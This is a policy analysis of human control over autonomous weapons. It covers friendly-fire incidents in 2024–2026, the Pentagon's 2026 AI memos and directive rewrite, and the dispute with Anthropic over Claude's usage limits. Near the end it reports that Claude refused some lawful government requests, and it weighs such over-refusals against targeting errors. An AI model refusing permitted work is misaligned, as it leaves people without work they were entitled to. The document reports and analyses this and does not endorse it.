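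The war used up interceptors quickly. HuffPost Greece cites estimates by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that the United States had about 2,300 Patriot missiles before the campaign and 1,030 at the ceasefire. A crew that fires a Patriot missile at a cheap drone may not have one left for a ballistic missile. Aktuálně.cz's *Američané bolestně podcenili Ukrajince* concludes from Ukraine's experience that knowing when not to fire is as important as knowing when to fire. Software can apply a fixed rule, such as saving Patriot for ballistic missiles, but a person should probably decide how much risk to one town is acceptable today to protect another tomorrow.

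Britzky (2026), in *US race to counter Iranian drones echoes response to roadside bombs*, reports that the US Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs told lawmakers in March that air defences could not intercept all of Iran's drones. One had already killed six American soldiers at an operations centre in Kuwait. Scanlon (2026), in *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower*, reports that Iran also hit radars and satellite communications at bases in five Gulf countries. Such strikes are a particular danger to remotely supervised weapons, because the supervisor depends on both radar and satellite communications.

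Crews also faced frequent alarms. Anews' *US airmen faced 1,200 alert conditions during Operation Epic Fury* (2026) quotes the Air Force chief of staff, General Ken Wilsbach, who counted 1,200 "Alarm Red" alerts in the operation. If they all fell within its 38 days of combat missions, that is about 32 a day across the region. Patriot's trainers worried about nearly the opposite problem, long watches in which little happened, but frequent alarms may also lead people to stop responding. Wilsbach also announced a separate career field for defending bases, which could keep operators in the job long enough to become competent.

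### The USS Gettysburg, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American jets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One destroyed an F/A-18 Super Hornet just after its two crew members ejected. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind a second jet. The cruiser's crew had also targeted a third but did not fire on it. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's inquiry, released a year after the incident.

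The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles. The Houthis had fired drones and missiles at the ships that night, sooner than the Americans expected after their air strikes on Yemen. The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the jets appeared on the ship's system as "unknown".

The equipment that should have helped the crew correct this belief was not working properly. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the system for telling friend from foe had failed repeatedly in earlier weeks, and that the watch crew did not know it was failing that night. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage so a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead had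 a fault.

The Gettysburg's crew had little practice with the rest of the group. The ship had operated with the carrier for only seven of the 45 days before the accident. It was responsible for the group's air defence, but its officers had not helped to plan that day's strikes.

Investigators nevertheless blamed the captain's decision to fire, which they called "neither responsible nor prudent" given all the information available to him. The Navy removed him from command in January 2025. A person was in the loop, but the crew's expectations shaped what they saw, as they had on the Vincennes in 1988. The equipment failures resembled those behind the Patriot accidents of 2003.

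Being able to stop the firing also did little to help. One of the aircrew called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the officer running the watch did not order anyone to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Both missiles had left the ship within about a minute. An order in the first 30 seconds might have prevented the second launch, but after five minutes it could have protected only the third jet.

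The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and has started 15 training initiatives. The identification fault turned out to affect many of its ships. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the accident to poor joint training, too little challenge from the cruiser's crew and a lack of cohesion, and does not mention the equipment. This account is too simple, because crew members might well have challenged the captain if they had received a clear warning that the identification system was down. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that officials considered the accident preventable despite the pressure of combat.

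The jets were also returning to base, which made them vulnerable because a returning aircraft flies towards the place the defence is protecting, as an attacker would. The British Tornado lost in 2003 was returning to base too. In April 2024, American fighters landed to rearm while their base's defences were shooting down Iranian weapons overhead. Agreed return routes and a current list of aircraft still in the air can protect returning aircraft whether a person or a computer decides to fire.

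### Wrong targets and falling missiles, 2024 to 2026

The deadliest known air defence error in this period occurred on 25 December 2024, when a Russian missile damaged an Azerbaijan Airlines passenger jet approaching Grozny while Ukrainian drones were attacking the area. The jet crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. In October 2025, President Putin acknowledged that Russian missiles had exploded near it. Russia could have protected the airliner, even from a crew that misread its radar, by closing the airspace before its crews began firing.

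At about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the day after the drone attack that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait, three US Air Force F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), the official US statement, attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which many readers would take to mean ground-based missiles. But people familiar with the case soon told reporters they suspected a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites reports that a single pilot fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones.

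If those reports are right, a person made the same mistake three times in a row. The chance to stop after the first error, which Scharre counts in favour of human operators, helps only if somebody recognises the error in time. A former American fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the shootdown was "perplexing", because pilots should query the other aircraft electronically and, if they get no friendly reply, identify it by eye. Three Iranian pilots later claimed on state television that their own raid on an American camp had caused the confusion (Binnie, 2026, *Iran conflict 2026*), but the claim serves Iranian propaganda and has no independent support.

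A week later, an explosion over the Mahazza neighbourhood in Bahrain injured 32 civilians, including children. The US military said an Iranian drone had struck the area. On 21 March, Bahrain acknowledged that a Patriot missile was involved, as Landay, Pell and El Dahan (2026) reported for Reuters. It said the missile had hit an Iranian drone in mid-air and saved lives. Deccan Chronicle's *Bahrain Blast Linked to Likely US-Run Patriot Missile* notes that neither Bahrain nor the United States has provided evidence of a drone.

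*Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, by Lewis, Duitsman and Lair, reconstructs the missile's path from video of the launch and images of the damage. It concludes with "moderate-to-high confidence" that an American-operated Patriot missile flew over the neighbourhood and that its explosion at low altitude caused most of the damage. The analysis found no drone debris. It is unclear whether the crew approved the shot or had the battery in automatic mode. Even correctly identifying the target would not have removed the danger to the people below, which depends on where the battery stands and the directions in which its commander allows it to fire.

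In the latest case, an American F-16 went down off Oman on 4 December 2026, and a drone boat rescued its pilot. Gordon (2026) reports in *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* that people familiar with the initial review believe another American fighter shot it down. The official investigation has not yet established the cause.

Soldiers can also misjudge an aircraft when there is no mass attack. On 28 September 2025, Danish troops guarding Ukrainian pilots at a training area fired at what they took for a drone. They said they had seen it at 150 to 200 metres, some ten minutes after an airliner passed at 2,800 metres. After witnesses disputed the timing, the army conceded that the troops might have fired as the airliner passed, according to Antena 3's *Danemarca ar fi încercat să doboare un avion de pasageri*. The evidence does not establish the headline's suggestion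 that Denmark tried to shoot down an airliner.

In each of these cases where public evidence shows or suggests who decided to fire, it was a person. This is a reason to doubt that human approval alone will protect friendly aircraft during an attack. It does not show that computers would have done better, because militaries may not disclose errors by automatic systems and rarely count the friendly drones they shoot down.

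### When a defensive weapon can attack

An interceptor drone and an attack drone both need a motor, a camera, a warhead and software that recognises a target and steers towards it. Engineers might be able to turn an interceptor into an attack drone just by training the software to recognise trucks instead of Shaheds and letting the drone dive to the ground. Its small warhead would do little against a tank but could destroy a truck or kill a soldier.

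Ukrainian units already use the same gun against ground targets and drones. A photo caption in *War's next tech leap* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a machine-gun turret on a ground robot, which an operator controls with a tablet from a dugout that may be hundreds of metres away. The robot can fight on the ground at night and also shoot at low-flying drones. As long as a person aims and fires, the type of target hardly affects human control. It would matter a great deal if the army let the turret fire automatically at drones, because only its software would then prevent it from firing automatically at people.

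Fedorov's "Army of Robots" project combines defence and attack. Farrell (2026) reports in *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative* that he announced it at a technology conference in Lviv on 26 September 2026, two months after President Zelensky dismissed him. It is a private venture that will invest in companies and develop and test its own machines. Mediafax's *Ucraina anunță un nou proiect militar* (2026) lists cheap interceptor missiles and AI attack systems among its products, along with humanoid robots that could reload a machine gun, change a battery or install a sensor. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine's former defense minister, dismissed suddenly, has announced Army of Robots* that the target price is $10,000 to $20,000 per robot and that tens of thousands are needed.

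Fedorov wants a humanoid robot to kill an enemy soldier within six months. Within a year, he wants robots to capture a position without infantry, according to The Indian Express' *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches 'Army of Robots' initiative*. The narrator of the project's AI-generated video promises that people will control the machines from a safe distance. Mediafax, however, reports that the humanoids are to operate autonomously together with drones and ground vehicles. Both could be true if people choose the mission and the machines carry it out, but then it matters a great deal whether a person or a machine selects the soldier to be killed.

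These are ambitions, and the robots now in service mostly deliver supplies or evacuate the wounded. Such tasks made up most of the more than 7,000 ground robot missions that Ukraine's defence ministry counted in January 2026, according to 24ur. The Indian Express notes that soldiers still have to move in and hold the ground after assaults by uncrewed vehicles alone.

A defensive weapon can also take part in an attack while still firing only at the same kind of target. Suppose an automatic gun on a vehicle shoots down any hostile drone within 2 km. While the vehicle is parked, the gun covers about 13 square km, which a commander can check for friendly aircraft and for villages where stray rounds might land. If the vehicle advances 10 km with the gun still on automatic, the gun covers about 53 square km in total (π × 2² + 4 × 10), most of it enemy territory that nobody on the vehicle's side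 has checked.

The gun is still defending the vehicle, and under the Pentagon's 2023 rules it could be exempt from senior review even if the vehicle were an uncrewed assault robot. The exemption is reasonable for the choice of target, since a drone is the same kind of target anywhere. But the commander knows less about the surroundings with every kilometre the vehicle travels. An army could require the gun to stop at the edge of the area its commander has checked until a person extends that area.

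Designers could keep an interceptor from being used as an attack drone by programming it not to engage any target that is stationary or less than 50 metres above the ground, and by making this restriction removable only at a depot. Attackers who learned of the restriction would fly their drones below 50 metres.

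## The Pentagon's turn towards speed in 2026

In 2026, the Pentagon's leaders made speed their main aim for military AI and drones. The orders they made public affect how fast weapons reach troops, who can waive the checks, and what happens to an official who says no. None of these orders lets a weapon fire where the 2023 directive would have forbidden it. The changes still matter for human control, because people exercise much of that control before a weapon fires.

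### The January memo

On 9 January, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force. *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026) sets out the plan. In it, Hegseth called military AI a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which AI researchers use to mean how well a system does what its developers and users intend. An imperfectly aligned weapon could attack something its commander never meant it to attack, the kind of failure Directive 3000.09 exists to prevent.

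The memo launched seven projects, two of which bear directly on the use of force. Swarm Forge brings together elite units and technology companies to find new ways of fighting with AI and against it. Breaking Defense suggests that this could include software that coordinates a defence against missiles and drone swarms at superhuman speed. Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. An agent could take part in it by collecting images for an analyst or by ordering the strike. Hegseth did not specify at which step a person must decide, and the memo mentions neither human judgement nor Directive 3000.09.

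The memo's wording on testing is ambiguous. Hegseth told the department to eliminate "blockers to" several things, including data sharing, testing and certification. Read literally, this means removing whatever gets in the way of testing, such as a shortage of test ranges. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he saw testing itself as an obstacle.

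A new Barrier Removal Board, which the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering convenes monthly, can waive "non-statutory requirements". Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not law, so on its face the board could waive the directive's testing requirements or even senior review. Under the directive, only the Deputy Secretary can waive senior review, and only for urgent military need. It is unclear from the memo which rule prevails. Congress requires notice of waivers under the directive, but the Pentagon could argue that the board's waivers are made under the memo and so don't require notice. There is no public evidence that the board has waived any part of the directive, and it has no power to waive the law of war.

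Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. That poses little risk for office work, but the 2023 directive requires testers to recheck a weapon after changes. If a weapon depended on such a model and a proper retest took 45 days, the Pentagon would have to miss the 30-day deadline or field the new version before the tests were finished.

Officials will measure the January projects by how fast they deploy, how long their operational cycles take, how much people use them and what they contribute to missions. Future funding will depend mainly on the last two. No measure explicitly counts errors, so a project manager whose system reaches troops in four months with an undiscovered fault would look better, at least for a while, than one who takes six months and fixes the fault.

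The memo also told officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services, a term at issue in the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic that year.

### AI that initiates, people who monitor

In April, the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine without announcing it. The doctrine sets out how the US armed forces decide what to strike. Those decisions often take a staff hours or days of work, unlike a ship's defence against a missile. Bloomberg News reviewed the document and described it in June. A new chapter on the future of targeting contrasts today's "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This change would move the person from in the loop to what is informally called on the loop.

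The chapter also warns that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Robert Work made much the same argument in 2016, when he was Deputy Secretary, and it now appears in the document that military staffs use to plan strikes.

Bloomberg calls the doctrine the most explicit sign so far that the Pentagon is focused on removing people from life-and-death decisions. This slightly overstates the case, because the chapter describes a possible future and the doctrine also warns commanders against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war, whatever tools they use. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not supply them.

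The meaning of "actions" is also unclear. Suppose software detects what may be a missile launcher in a satellite image. It could send a drone for a closer look, put the object on a list of possible targets, assign an aircraft to it, or order the aircraft to fire. If AI initiates only the first three, a person must still approve the strike, though the software will have shaped what that person sees. If AI initiates the fourth, the person monitoring it can only veto the strike.

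When Bloomberg asked for comment, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This is consistent with the doctrine, because the official was describing present practice and the chapter describes a possible future. But Phalanx and Aegis can select and strike targets by themselves in their automatic modes, so the second claim is true only if "AI technologies" excludes the conventional software in those systems.

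The phrase "critical operational decisions" is also flexible. A captain who switches a gun to automatic has made a critical decision, even if nobody approves the shots that follow. The statement describes a practice rather than a rule. Directive 3000.09 has never required a human in the loop, so the Pentagon could abandon the practice without rewriting the directive, although many of the resulting weapons would need senior review.

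The revision also added guidance on reducing civilian harm. Weeks earlier, the Pentagon had announced an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school beside an Iranian naval base in Minab. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the changes came from a process lasting several years, and it isn't clear whether they reflect the war with Iran. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could prevent mistakes, for example by comparing a proposed target with public maps and alerting a person to anything odd. This seems a good use of AI, because an unnecessary alert takes an analyst only a few minutes to check. But analysts may take the absence of an alert as proof that a target is safe to strike.

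The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it. The newest public version dates from 2018, so outsiders must judge the current doctrine from the passages Bloomberg quoted.

### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until about 3 September, to issue an updated Directive 3000.09. The new text must account for AI's "rapidly evolving capabilities", respect the chain of command and follow the memorandum's general policy. The Pentagon must also review the directive every year.

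That policy could support a directive with a wider exemption from senior review, because officials must eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It could also support one with stricter duties than those of 2023, because officials must test AI rigorously and ensure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". This is weaker than a requirement to approve each shot, and perhaps weaker than a requirement to be able to stop one. If a drone attacked the wrong truck and its operator then grounded the rest of the fleet, the operator would have monitored an outcome and taken corrective action. Under the 2023 directive, the test is whether people could exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, which includes the decision to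 launch the drone. Replacing that standard with controllability would give up an important part of human control, though the memorandum does not require the Pentagon to do so.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) defends the policy by arguing that AI can protect troops and make strikes more precise, with less harm to civilians, and that a chain of command from voters through the President to the soldier keeps people accountable. The claim about accountability is broader than the memorandum supports. Its section on accountability makes commanders answer for obligations about free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, but does not mention attacks on the wrong target. Commanders are already responsible for those attacks under the law of war and military law, and the memorandum adds little to that responsibility.

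The memorandum also focuses much more on suppliers than on weapons. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, a collection of expert reactions from the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency, sees its purpose as managing the government's dependence on AI infrastructure it does not own. The memorandum requires agencies to make sure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable or alter an AI system that troops depend on. This protects the government's control over its suppliers, but it doesn't give the soldier using the system any more control over what the system does.

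The memorandum also rescinded NSM-25, President Biden's memorandum on the same subject, and "associated guidance". That guidance apparently includes an October 2024 framework that barred agencies from using AI to remove a human from the loop in actions critical to a president's decisions on nuclear weapons. The new memorandum's public text has no equivalent rule, though it provides for a classified annex. The Pentagon had separately made a similar promise to keep a human in the loop in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

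### A deadline without a public text

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. As far as the public knows, the 2023 directive still applies, with its standard of appropriate human judgement, its exemption for supervised defensive weapons and its exclusion of cyber tools. The memorandum of 5 June mentions none of these provisions, so the Pentagon is free to keep or change each one. If Hegseth has changed the directive without publishing it, he must still notify the defence committees of Congress.

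The memorandum also told intelligence and defence officials to submit standard methods for testing AI within 120 days, or by about 3 October. That was a month after the Pentagon's deadline for revising its rules on autonomous weapons. A late directive may therefore be better than a hasty one, since it could at least refer to those methods.

Yearly reviews would be a large change, since more than ten years passed between the first directive and its only substantial revision. They would let officials clarify terms such as "time-critical" much sooner. But a weapon can take several years to develop, so the rules might change two or three times between its first senior review and its second. Companies would find it harder to know what they had to prove, and each yearly review would give officials another chance to relax a rule that was delaying a favoured project.

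Outside experts disagree about how much of the directive to rewrite. Just Security argues that the definitions need an update but not an overhaul. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further, proposing to extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that commands munitions and directs force. The directive would then cover every military AI agent whose work "can lead to a kill" or to destruction.

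The proposal addresses a gap. Suppose an AI agent selects 50 targets and sends a different homing missile to each one. Each missile attacks only the target it was given, so an official who assessed each missile separately might classify them all as semi-autonomous, even though no person selected any of the targets. The 2023 definitions arguably cover this already, because they require a human operator to select a semi-autonomous weapon's targets, but an explicit rule would be safer.

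However, "can lead to a kill" is much too broad, since it would cover a program that schedules fuel deliveries to a bomber. A rule covering software that selects targets or orders weapons to engage them would be more workable. Officials would also have to decide how this rule fits with the cyber exclusion, since an agent that directs missiles and also breaks into enemy computers would be only partly covered by the directive.

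### Friendly fire and the loss of bases

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned Hegseth in a letter that an update that weakened safeguards or disrupted reviews could cause friendly fire and harm civilians (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He thought 90 days might be too short to analyse these risks, and he asked how the Pentagon would protect troops if it compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

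The record partly supports these fears. Before Patriot shot down any aircraft in Iraq, tests had shown that it tended to misclassify them. Testing therefore helps only if somebody has the time and authority to act on the results, and a shorter schedule reduces both. But in the recent friendly fire cases where public evidence shows who decided to fire, it was usually a person. Testing the software more would not, by itself, have prevented those losses. Gallego allowed for this by also asking about targeting recommendations that AI gives to people.

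The most original part of his letter is about foreign bases. American forces depend on other governments for bases and permission to fly overhead, and a government might withdraw these if an American weapon killed its citizens. An adversary could therefore gain by deliberately causing such an accident. For example, Iran might learn which speeds and heights make an automatic defence system fire, then fly a cheap decoy on a course that brought the interceptor down over a city in the Gulf. The host government might then close the base, even though the decoy had failed as an attack on it.

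This is plausible, although recent experience suggests host governments do not react so quickly. After the explosion over a Bahraini neighbourhood in March, Bahrain's government defended the use of the Patriot missile involved. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had studied the danger, whether it briefs allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the group that develops such weapons has its own staff for preventing civilian harm. He wanted answers by 26 June.

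### Counter-drone weapons and the cost of delay

On 28 September, Hegseth signed a memo on defences against drones, which the Pentagon released four days later. It requires officials who approve counter-drone weapons to treat delay as an operational risk. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the Pentagon's announcement as reprinted by the St. Kitts Nevis Observer, gives the main rules. Lawyers should generally finish reviewing a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. If an official has not acted on a request within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office.

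The memo changes the scrutiny these weapons get before forces receive them, but not the rules on how forces may use them afterward. A guard who needed permission to shoot down a drone in August still needed it in October.

That scrutiny matters more for counter-drone weapons than for most others. A supervised weapon that defends a base against drones is already exempt from senior review under the 2023 directive, so the main checks left are the ordinary tests and the legal and safety reviews. The memo speeds up some of these checks. The Pentagon presumably exempted such weapons from senior review assuming that the ordinary process would be thorough.

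Ten days may be enough for a lawyer to review a jammer much like others already in service, but a gun that selects its own targets near an airport may take longer, because the lawyer has to understand what the software might mistake for a drone. The rule has some flexibility, since it applies only "generally" and the ten days begin once the lawyer has the necessary information. A careful lawyer could insist on test results first, but might then have to explain the delay.

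According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, each refusal also needs a signed explanation, which goes to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone office. Commanders are supposed to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, which is sensible, but the paperwork favours approval. An official with doubts about a weapon can approve it without sending the task force a justification, but must defend a refusal to an office whose job is to get such weapons into use.

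A corrected copy of the memo, dated 5 November, tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the correction also changed the route for completed legal reviews, which now reach the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel. The lawyers have finished their reviews by then, so the change is less worrying than it may sound.

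The corrected copy also omits a sentence about coordinating a "fielding review" with that deputy's help. The Pentagon has not explained the deletion. A footnote describes the changes as removing references to the deputy, so Hegseth probably changed who assists with the review rather than abolishing it.

Officials argue that delay gets people killed. Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon would not let "self-imposed restrictions" hold up its defences against drones. The task force's spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Adam Scher, told Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, that the threat was moving faster than the bureaucracy. The argument has force, since a single Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait in March, and a defence that is waiting for approval for its radio frequencies can't protect anyone. But it is not publicly known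 whether slow approvals contributed to those deaths.

The value of a review depends on how often the weapon is needed. Suppose a new gun would save two lives a month at a base under frequent attack. Delaying it three months for a review would lead to six deaths. If the review found a fault that would otherwise kill one person every ten months, fixing it would save 3.6 lives over three years, so waiting would be a mistake. At a base in the United States where the gun would save only one life every ten months, the same delay would lead to 0.3 deaths on average, and the fix would still save 3.6 lives.

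The memo deals largely with bases and other sites in the United States. Unauthorised drones there have so far mostly raised fears of spying, and many more airliners and private aircraft fly overhead than in a war zone. The best evidence that delays lead to deaths comes from the Gulf. Officials could reasonably have set different deadlines for the two settings, or for jammers and guns.

Interim approvals are the best idea in the memo. According to ExecutiveGov, when testing points to low or manageable risk, officials can approve a weapon for a limited time or with conditions while staff finish the longer-term documentation. In the example of the base under attack, troops could use the gun immediately if the first tests went well. If the full review then found the fault after three months and engineers fixed it, the expected deaths from the early start would be 0.3 instead of six. An official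 could also require a person to approve every shot until the review ended.

But this works only if somebody monitors how the weapon behaves in service and the approval expires. Hegseth's January memo depends on the same kind of monitoring, since it calls for feedback from operators within days and updates faster than an enemy can adapt. Under the 2023 directive, senior reviewers must verify that somebody will monitor a weapon after fielding, but some weapons, including supervised defences against drones, are exempt from their review.

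### One command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. The team setting it up calls itself Project Agincourt. Its leaders issued a timetable on 30 November, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

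| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the joint force and direct the services on career fields for robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress on the command's powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Propose a commander to the President |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

A new unified command needs authorisation from Congress. The project's leaders wrote that if Congress does not pass the legislation, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has. The command could therefore begin much of its work before Congress decides what it may do.

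The announced plan does not change the rules on human control. The 2023 directive applies however the Pentagon buys a weapon, so the command's weapons would need the same reviews as the Army's or the Navy's. But the command's mission statement stresses building uncrewed systems rapidly and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying enemy weapons with cheaper ones, and does not mention reliability or human judgement. A commander judged by speed and cost will have good reasons to seek exemptions and waivers.

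Centralisation had already begun in June, when Hegseth created a single manager for uncrewed systems. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* puts autonomy and swarming software in the manager's portfolio, along with defences against drones. Centralisation could make weapons safer if engineers who find a fault in one system check all the others for it, but it could also spread faults faster, since many different weapons may come to share the same software.

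The career fields may strengthen human control more than anything else in the plan. Unlike many Patriot crews, operators who spend their careers with autonomous weapons would have time to learn when the software goes wrong. The benefit depends on whether the services train them to question the software or only to operate more drones at once.

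## Limits set by a supplier and by Congress in 2026

The Pentagon can rewrite or waive most of its own rules on autonomous weapons. In 2026, two outside bodies tried to set limits that the Pentagon could not change alone. The AI company Anthropic insisted on one in its terms for supplying models, and the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote another into the annual defence bill. By early December, the Pentagon had won an appeal that let it exclude Anthropic's models, and Congress had not passed the bill.

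### What Anthropic's terms ruled out

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's language model Claude since 2024. In March 2025, the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work with looser terms than commercial customers get. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the military could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence, but the terms always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

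Anthropic's terms left much the same gap for cyber operations as the Pentagon's directive. The directive would not cover an AI agent that broke into an enemy network and chose its own targets there, and Anthropic's terms would probably have allowed such an agent unless its attack was likely to kill someone.

The ban also allowed Claude to support operations in which people decided what to strike. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that the military used Claude in the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and on the first day of the war with Iran.

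The wording that Lin quotes makes no exception for defensive weapons. Read literally, it would have barred the use of Claude in a ship's automatic missile defence system if that system's missiles could kill. In practice, this would have made little difference to the Navy, because Phalanx and Aegis don't need a language model.

In emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. Language models can act in ways their developers did not intend, and the risk grows when they act with little supervision. Amodei wrote that the limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", and that he was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations.

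That argument concerns present models, so it may not apply to better ones. But Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", an objection that would remain however well a model performed in tests. Lin's summary of the emails gives no error rates, so outsiders can't judge how far Claude fell short of what a weapon would need.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the ban. It could not see the Pentagon's requests to Claude, or alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. If an officer had connected Claude to a weapon that chose its own targets, the company would probably have learned of it only from someone else.

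### Why the Pentagon wanted any lawful use

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools, and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Hegseth's January memo then made "any lawful use" a standard term for AI contracts.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a company's products from sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply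 Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the designation would treat Anthropic as a danger, while using the Act would treat it as essential to national security.

A company that accepts the term "any lawful use" agrees in advance to whatever level of human judgement the Pentagon later considers appropriate. The law of war restricts what a force may attack, but no American statute requires a person to approve each shot, and Directive 3000.09 is a policy that the Pentagon can change. In June, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that its AI did not select or strike targets by itself. If so, the ban would have changed little at the time, and the two sides were mainly arguing about who could lift it later.

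Michael wrote that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said that, at a meeting in December 2025, the company's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage terms. But if Michael's account is accurate, the arrangement was bad for defence, because a crew with ten seconds to stop a supersonic missile can't telephone a supplier. The two sides could have avoided the problem by agreeing in advance on a written exception for supervised missile defence.

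The Pentagon also worried that Claude might refuse a lawful task. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary that favours the Pentagon, says that, according to the record in the appeal, Claude refused some government requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages that described violence. These refusals came from the model's behaviour and were a separate problem from the contract.

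How much a refusal matters depends on the time available. Suppose a model wrongly refuses one lawful request in 200 and misidentifies one target in 200. Over 1,000 requests and 1,000 target identifications, it would produce five wrongful refusals and five wrong targets. A planning staff with a day to spare can do the five refused tasks by hand, but it cannot undo five strikes on the wrong targets. A crew under missile attack has no time to work around a refusal, so in fast defence the Pentagon's worry about refusals is about as serious as Anthropic's worry about wrong targets.

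Anthropic did not give in, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. On the morning of 4 March, the day the formal notice arrived, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

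### Two courts and two statutes

The Pentagon had used two different laws to designate Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts, and they reached opposite results.

Lin ruled for Anthropic in San Francisco on 27 August. The law before her defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. She held that this meant hidden attacks and did not cover a company that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and that Hegseth had not properly considered milder measures. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with the company at the time, instead of the intelligence official whom Pentagon regulations require. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding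 contractors to do any business with Anthropic.

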